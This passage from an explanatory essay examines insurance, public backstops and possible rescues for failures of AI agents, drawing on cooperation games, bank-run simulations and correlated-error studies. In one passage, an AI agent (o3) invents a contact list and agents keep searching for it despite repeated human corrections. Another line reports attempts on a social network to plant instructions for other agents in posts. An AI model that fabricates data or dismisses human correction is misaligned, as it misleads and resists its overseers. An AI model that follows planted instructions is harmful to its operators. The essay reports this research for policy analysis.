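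Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In a 2025 study cited by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. A single mutual would not have to compete for the developers' business, but its owners would be the firms it inspected. It would also have only a few companies to share a large loss, and one of them might already be in trouble.

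### The case for public money

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. Under that act, each nuclear operator carries private insurance, the industry pays for losses above that through charges after an accident, and the federal government covers the rest. With $500 million of private insurance and a $20 billion industry pool, a $60 billion AI catastrophe would leave the government to pay $39.5 billion.

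CSIS argues that a failure in a widely used AI model would resemble a terrorist attack or a nuclear accident more than ordinary business losses. Private insurers were willing to cover terrorism and nuclear accidents only after governments agreed to take the largest losses. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, whereas AI models run in millions of business processes. CSIS therefore proposes collecting data on losses before opening the scheme.

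The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber risks. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards, though they do not rule out government help. They also warn that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance acts as a subsidy and has created moral hazard.

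CSIS replies that the backstop will cost the government nothing if the optimists are right. That overlooks how the backstop affects behavior before any failure. In the model of Bernard and colleagues, banks contribute nothing if they know the state will pay for the whole rescue. Developers that expect public money might likewise build a smaller fund of their own. Making the industry pay first, as under Price-Anderson, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

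Some of the people making these arguments have a stake in the outcome. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has a lead author who works for AIUC, which sells insurance for agents. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private verifiers for AI, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends such verifiers.

### Paying for damage and stopping its spread

These funds would mainly compensate people after a loss. The rescues of banks and LTCM were meant to keep one failure from causing others, and the money had to arrive within hours or days. Suppose a shared fault makes 1,000 companies' agents pay the wrong suppliers one morning. A compensation fund would repay the companies after checking their claims. A rescue would stop the remaining payments and lend cash that day to companies that could no longer pay their bills.

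The Agentic Risk Standard settles each job separately and has no way to stop other agents with the same fault, so it does not provide a coordinated rescue. Its collateral requirements did prevent 12 to 23 percent of failures in a simulation, because some risky jobs never went ahead. Quick payment of a claim might also keep a user from defaulting on someone else, as long as the underwriter was solvent. Afroze's pools would pay victims faster than a lawsuit would, though only after an investigation.

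Trout and colleagues come closer to proposing a rescue. They suggest that insurers help develop "circuit-breakers" for the agent economy and include containment in the response to an incident. A circuit breaker could stop losses from spreading, much as closing the stock exchange stopped forced sales there in 1914, but it would not supply cash to firms that had already lost money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that a dedicated insurer could also take part in the government's emergency planning.

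A public backstop might stop a different kind of contagion, in which insurers all withdraw cover after a disaster. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the terrorism insurance market collapsed, halting large construction projects and grounding airliners until governments intervened. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if it led to a similar withdrawal and a wider slowdown.

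To prevent this, insurers would have to know in advance which events the government would cover. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers refused to pay for damage from a 2017 cyberattack because they considered it an act of war. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, did not end until a settlement in January 2024.

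## Whether AI agents or their operators could carry out a rescue

AI agents might carry out a rescue themselves by lending to one another, taking over one another's work or agreeing to stop. Or their operators, the companies that run them, might provide money, staff and computing capacity. Agents would be faster, but they can spend only what their operators have authorized, so a rescue by agents depends on decisions people made earlier.

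A rescue by AI agents or by their operators is still hypothetical. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found that the companies they consulted seldom deliberately connect agents to one another. Reid and colleagues expect this to change, and describe how failures could then spread.

### What could spread, and what a rescuer would supply

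Agents often accept wrong results from other agents and build on them. In 2025 four agents were organizing an event in the AI Village, a public experiment, when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

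These agents needed verified data, not money, and even verified data did not help until a person ended the search. Operators can also restore a system to an earlier state or replace the faulty agent, but they cannot take back a payment that has already reached another company. A replacement agent will not help if it reads the same bad source. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts. If an agent followed such instructions, extra computing capacity would only help it spread them faster.

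Agents can also use up a shared resource. Reid and colleagues give the example of a daily allowance of credits for an outside software service. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 credits a day and have used them all by noon. A rescuer could lend them another 1,000 against the next day's allowance, which would work if the heavy use happened only once. If they need 2,000 every day, they would start the next morning with a debt and no credits. The rescuer would then also have to limit each agent's use or pay for a larger allowance.

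The third danger is that many agents react alike. If one insurer cuts its price slightly, thousands of shopping agents might switch to it at once, force it to raise its price again, and then all move to the next. Reid and colleagues compare this to the crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped briefly wipe about $1 trillion off the value of American shares. They propose compulsory delays and circuit breakers.

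| Failure | What a rescuer could supply | Whether a loan would help |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs passed on | Verified data, an earlier version of the system, replacement agents | Only to pay bills while someone repairs the error |
| Shared resource exhausted | More credits or computing capacity, with limits on use | Yes, if the shortage is temporary |
| Many agents reacting alike | A pause, or cash for the firm they are leaving | Yes, if the firm is solvent and the loan is large enough |

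### Whether language models pay into a common fund

Early experiments gave little reason to expect agents to act together. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and most groups used it up. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to the models' inability to reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

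Better reasoning seemed to reduce cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. They multiplied the agents' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. With all seven in one group, each contributed token returned only about 0.23 to its contributor, so each agent did best by keeping its tokens while the others contributed. Agents could also choose a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem in steps before answering, contributed 9.2 and 5.4.

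Even in these results, more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. The reasoning model o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest.

Newer studies do not support such a rule either. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models, whether or not they were reasoning models, always chose the selfish option in games played once. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly in repeated games, and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The two studies are compatible because a player in a repeated game can gain later by cooperating now.

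Affonso found that the developer explained more of the difference between models than size or reasoning ability did. But cooperation also changed between generations of the same developer's models, falling from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's Flash models. An operator that joined a rescue pact using one version of a model could therefore find that the next version behaved quite differently. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points just by listing the two possible actions in the opposite order.

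A rescue usually needs a minimum sum, and Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested such a fund in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. Each agent keeps what it has left if the fund reaches 120; otherwise, all six lose their savings with probability p. If every agent contributes an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile only when p is above one half.

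The experiment covered five models and 3,950 games. Four contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk, including levels at which the fund was a waste of money. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. The contributions look more like habit than judgment, and operators could easily change them. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3. But at 90 percent risk it still contributed about 20, as did two other models.

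One unreliable member was enough to make many groups fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen tended to contribute steadily for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the fund at 118, 2 units short of the target. In games with a 90 percent risk of loss, this gave Qwen 22 units instead of 20 but only a one-in-ten chance of keeping them. Groups that had contributed more than they needed could absorb the shortfall.

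The agents in this game chose their last contributions at the same time, so none of them could make up the shortfall. A fund run by agents would need either a second round of contributions, like the one that closed the gap for LTCM, or a target set above the sum required.

### Simulated bank runs

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. The bank paid withdrawals first from cash, then by selling assets at a discount, and would survive if enough depositors stayed. In a second simulation, a borrower owed money to eight lenders whose loans fell due at different times. Seven language models each played every version five times, with copies of the same model filling all the roles.

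Fu and colleagues compared ordinary play with three ways for agents to commit themselves. In the first, the bank or borrower could pay agents that promised to stay. In the second, it could ask for the same promise without payment. In the third, the depositors or lenders could form a coalition that members could leave only after giving notice. The software enforced the promise in each case.

| Arrangement | Banks that survived | Borrowers that repaid everyone |
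|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 35 | 6 of 35 |
| Paid promises | 19 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Unpaid promises to the bank or borrower | 25 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Coalition of depositors or lenders | 26 of 35 | 20 of 35 |

Paying agents to promise to stay worked less well than asking them to, partly because each payment added to the debts of a bank already under pressure. Early promises seem to have mattered most. When agents had committed more than 45 percent of the money within three rounds, the rescue succeeded in 82 percent of simulations, compared with 37 percent when they had committed 10 percent or less. Part of this difference may come from the models themselves, since a model that readily promises to stay may also be less likely to withdraw.

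In the bank-run simulations, coalitions saved the bank in all 25 attempts with five of the models, but in only one of the ten attempts with the two GPT models. The coalitions brought in no new money, so they could not have saved an insolvent bank.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied groups of five agents sharing a fishery that shrank until it could feed only four. The agents could write rules as computer code and vote on them. Only 1 of 40 groups lasted 12 rounds without an agent starving. When Rehm gave the groups a common treasury of 100 units at the start, 11 of 40 did, and 10 of those kept all five members. Letting the agents reason longer also raised the number to 11, but all of those groups survived by removing members.

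Without such help, agents often proposed to remove a member and then voted against doing so. In a separate test of one such rule, only 8 percent of votes favored it when the ballot named the agent to be removed. Support rose to 55 percent when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. Agents may accept a rule on expulsion more readily before a crisis, when none of them can tell who would be expelled. New York's clearinghouse had such a rule before the panic of 1873.

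### When the rescuers share the fault

All these experiments assume that the agents are working properly. A shared fault could disable the possible rescuers along with the agent they are supposed to save.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often different models make the same mistake. According to Reid and colleagues, the study covered more than 350 models, and when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random wrong answers to four-choice questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models. A company that replaces a failed model with a rival's best one may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

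Later evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three models from Anthropic's Claude family on 46 science questions, and all four models got the same six wrong. They were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared. Multiple-choice tests can also make models seem to share gaps in knowledge when they don't. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the main pattern across 24 models, apart from general skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model. Agreement on exam questions also does not show how often two payment agents would fail on the same day.

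In the earlier example, a rescue needed at least six of ten firms to pay. If each firm has an independent 10 percent chance of being out of action, fewer than six remain in about one crisis in 600. But if five of the ten use the model that has just failed, only five remain and a rescue is impossible. Since most deployments rely on models from three developers, it would not be unusual for five of the ten firms to share a model.

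Operators are less exposed to this than agents. A company whose agents have stopped may still have money in the bank and staff who can send it. But it will want to use both for its own customers first, as New York's large banks did in 1893.

### A payment agent and ten others that depend on it

Suppose an online marketplace runs a payment agent that sends ten suppliers $10,000 each at nine every morning. Each supplier's agent uses the money to order stock by noon, and the supplier loses $3,000 of profit if its agent misses the deadline. One morning, the money does not arrive.

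| What has gone wrong | Where the $100,000 is | What the suppliers need |
|---|---|---|
| The payment agent has stopped | In the marketplace's account | A loan for a few hours, or another way to send the money |
| It has paid the wrong accounts | $60,000 is recoverable, $40,000 is lost | A loan, and someone to bear the loss |
| It is still paying the wrong accounts | Draining away | A halt before anyone sends more |

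In the first case a loan is worthwhile, because one day's interest on $100,000 at 6 percent a year is about $16 and the loan saves $30,000 of profit. In the second case, if the marketplace has no other assets, a lender that relied on it for repayment would lose $40,000. The suppliers could still rescue themselves by sharing that loss. Each would lose $4,000 with or without a rescue, but a rescue would save its $3,000 of profit. In the third case, any money that goes through the payment agent is likely to disappear as well.

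The suppliers' agents cannot tell a stoppage from a loss, because they see only that no payment has come. Only the marketplace can inspect its agent's records. Reid and colleagues suggest shared, tamper-evident logs, and cryptographic proofs that an account holds enough money without revealing the balance. Such a proof could distinguish the two cases within seconds, far faster than Morgan's examiners could check a firm's books. But it would not show whether the agent would send the next payment to the right place.

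Collateral is also a problem. Each supplier's most obvious asset is its $10,000 claim on the marketplace. With the New York clearinghouse's haircut, it could borrow $7,500 against that claim, leaving it $2,500 short. If $40,000 is gone, the claim is worth only $6,000, and the lender would lose $1,500 on each loan that a supplier could not repay. All ten claims are on the same debtor, so the lender could take all ten losses at once. Operators could avoid this by pledging other property, but an agent has none unless its operator provides it.

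The marketplace is the obvious organizer of a rescue because it knows all the suppliers, but it is also the debtor. It could require suppliers to pay into a rescue fund and exclude any that refused. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to call the parties together or set rules for them. An excluded agent could also return under a new name unless its identity was tied to a person or company. On Moltbook, researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. An agent has no job to lose and nobody can sue it, so the threat of expulsion works only if expulsion would affect its operator.

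The suppliers have three hours. Their agents could exchange money in seconds if they had permission, while staff at 11 companies would first have to find one another and agree on terms. LTCM's creditors needed two days, and some of the token holders who helped Aave took weeks to vote. But if the payment agent is still sending money to the wrong accounts, suppliers who lend quickly would lose their money before anyone noticed. The marketplace would do better to stop the payment agent first, and let the suppliers' agents lend directly to one another only after someone had found the cause.

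### Promises that software can enforce

The best argument for rescues among agents is that software can bind their operators before anyone knows who will fail. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed conditions. Money already deposited stays committed to those conditions even if the next version of a model is less cooperative. The experiments give this idea some support. Tewolde and colleagues found that capable models cooperated most when they could sign contracts for payments that depended on each other's actions, or hand their decisions to a mediator with a published plan. In Fu and colleagues' third simulation, 15 agents could pledge money to a project that needed 14 pledges, and got their money back if it fell short. With no other arrangement, 27 of 35 projects went ahead.

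A program could also apply the all-or-nothing rule in Leitner's model by paying for a rescue only if all ten firms in the earlier example had locked up their shares of the cost. But if one firm held back, the other nine could still go ahead without it once the program had returned their money. The program could prevent this by keeping the money locked until it was too late for a second attempt, but only if the nine had no other cash.

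Locking up money is also expensive if failures are rare. In the ten-firm example, each firm locks up 30 and gains 20 from a rescue. If it could have earned 6 percent a year on that money, the fund costs it 1.8 a year, and after 11 years without a failure it has lost almost as much as it would gain from a rescue. Firms could promise to pay later instead, but then there is again a risk that one of them refuses.

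Someone must also tell the program that a failure has happened. A program that pays whenever ten agents report a missing payment could not distinguish a payment agent that had stopped working from an insolvent marketplace, and one dishonest operator could register ten agents and file all the reports. Operators could limit the damage by letting the program cover small losses automatically and leaving larger ones to their staff. In the payment example, the program might immediately lend each supplier $1,000, but that would cover only a tenth of a $10,000 order.

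A program also cannot pay out what its members do not have. If a fault disabled a widely used model, thousands of companies would want computing capacity for a different one at once. A fund could buy some for its members, but while total capacity was fixed, this would mostly raise the price for everyone else.
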